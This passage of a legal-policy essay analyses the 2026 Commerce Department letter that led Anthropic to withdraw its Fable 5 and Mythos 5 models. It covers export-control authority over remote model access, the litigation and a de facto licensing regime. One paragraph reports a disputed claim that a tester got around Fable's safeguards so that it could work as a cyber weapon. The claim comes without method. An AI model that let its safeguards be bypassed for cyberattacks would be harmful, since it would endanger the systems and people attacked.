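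The framework matters more because of a letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Commerce told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

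The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in rival models.

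Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce gave for the order. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often used private letters to stop chip sales to China, but it had never issued one this broad.

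The bigger difficulty is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers, known as distillation. That argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because people can also reverse-engineer finished software, yet the rules do not treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests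 a better argument for Commerce, that particular answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But Commerce restricted the models themselves.

IEEPA would not have solved the problem. It covers services more easily than the export rules do, but a model's answers may fall under the exception for "informational materials" that protected TikTok in 2020.

Chesney's article bears only on the factual part of this dispute, which is whether Fable could help an attacker. Officials may know more about that than any judge. But a court could believe everything the government said about the danger and still rule against it, because whether remote access is an export is a question of law.

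The government has publicly shown little factual support for the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to an AI centre elsewhere in the department. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and he said the law did not require them to. The centre's technical expertise could justify deference if it had studied this particular flaw before the letter went out, but Kessler's reported answers don't establish that it had.

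A court may never rule on whether Commerce exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in June, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported its claim that Commerce had done so. No ruling has come to light. On June 26 Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, so a judge probably has little left to decide.

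Commerce dropped the restriction but still claims the power to impose it. Trump's June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly created no licensing requirement. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this makes the arrangement voluntary in name only. The main evidence is that two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and it may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, a developer that saw a competitor lose two products overnight has good reason to agree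 to such requests, even if it doubts that the order was legal. If it agrees, there is no lawsuit in which a judge could examine the government's factual claims.
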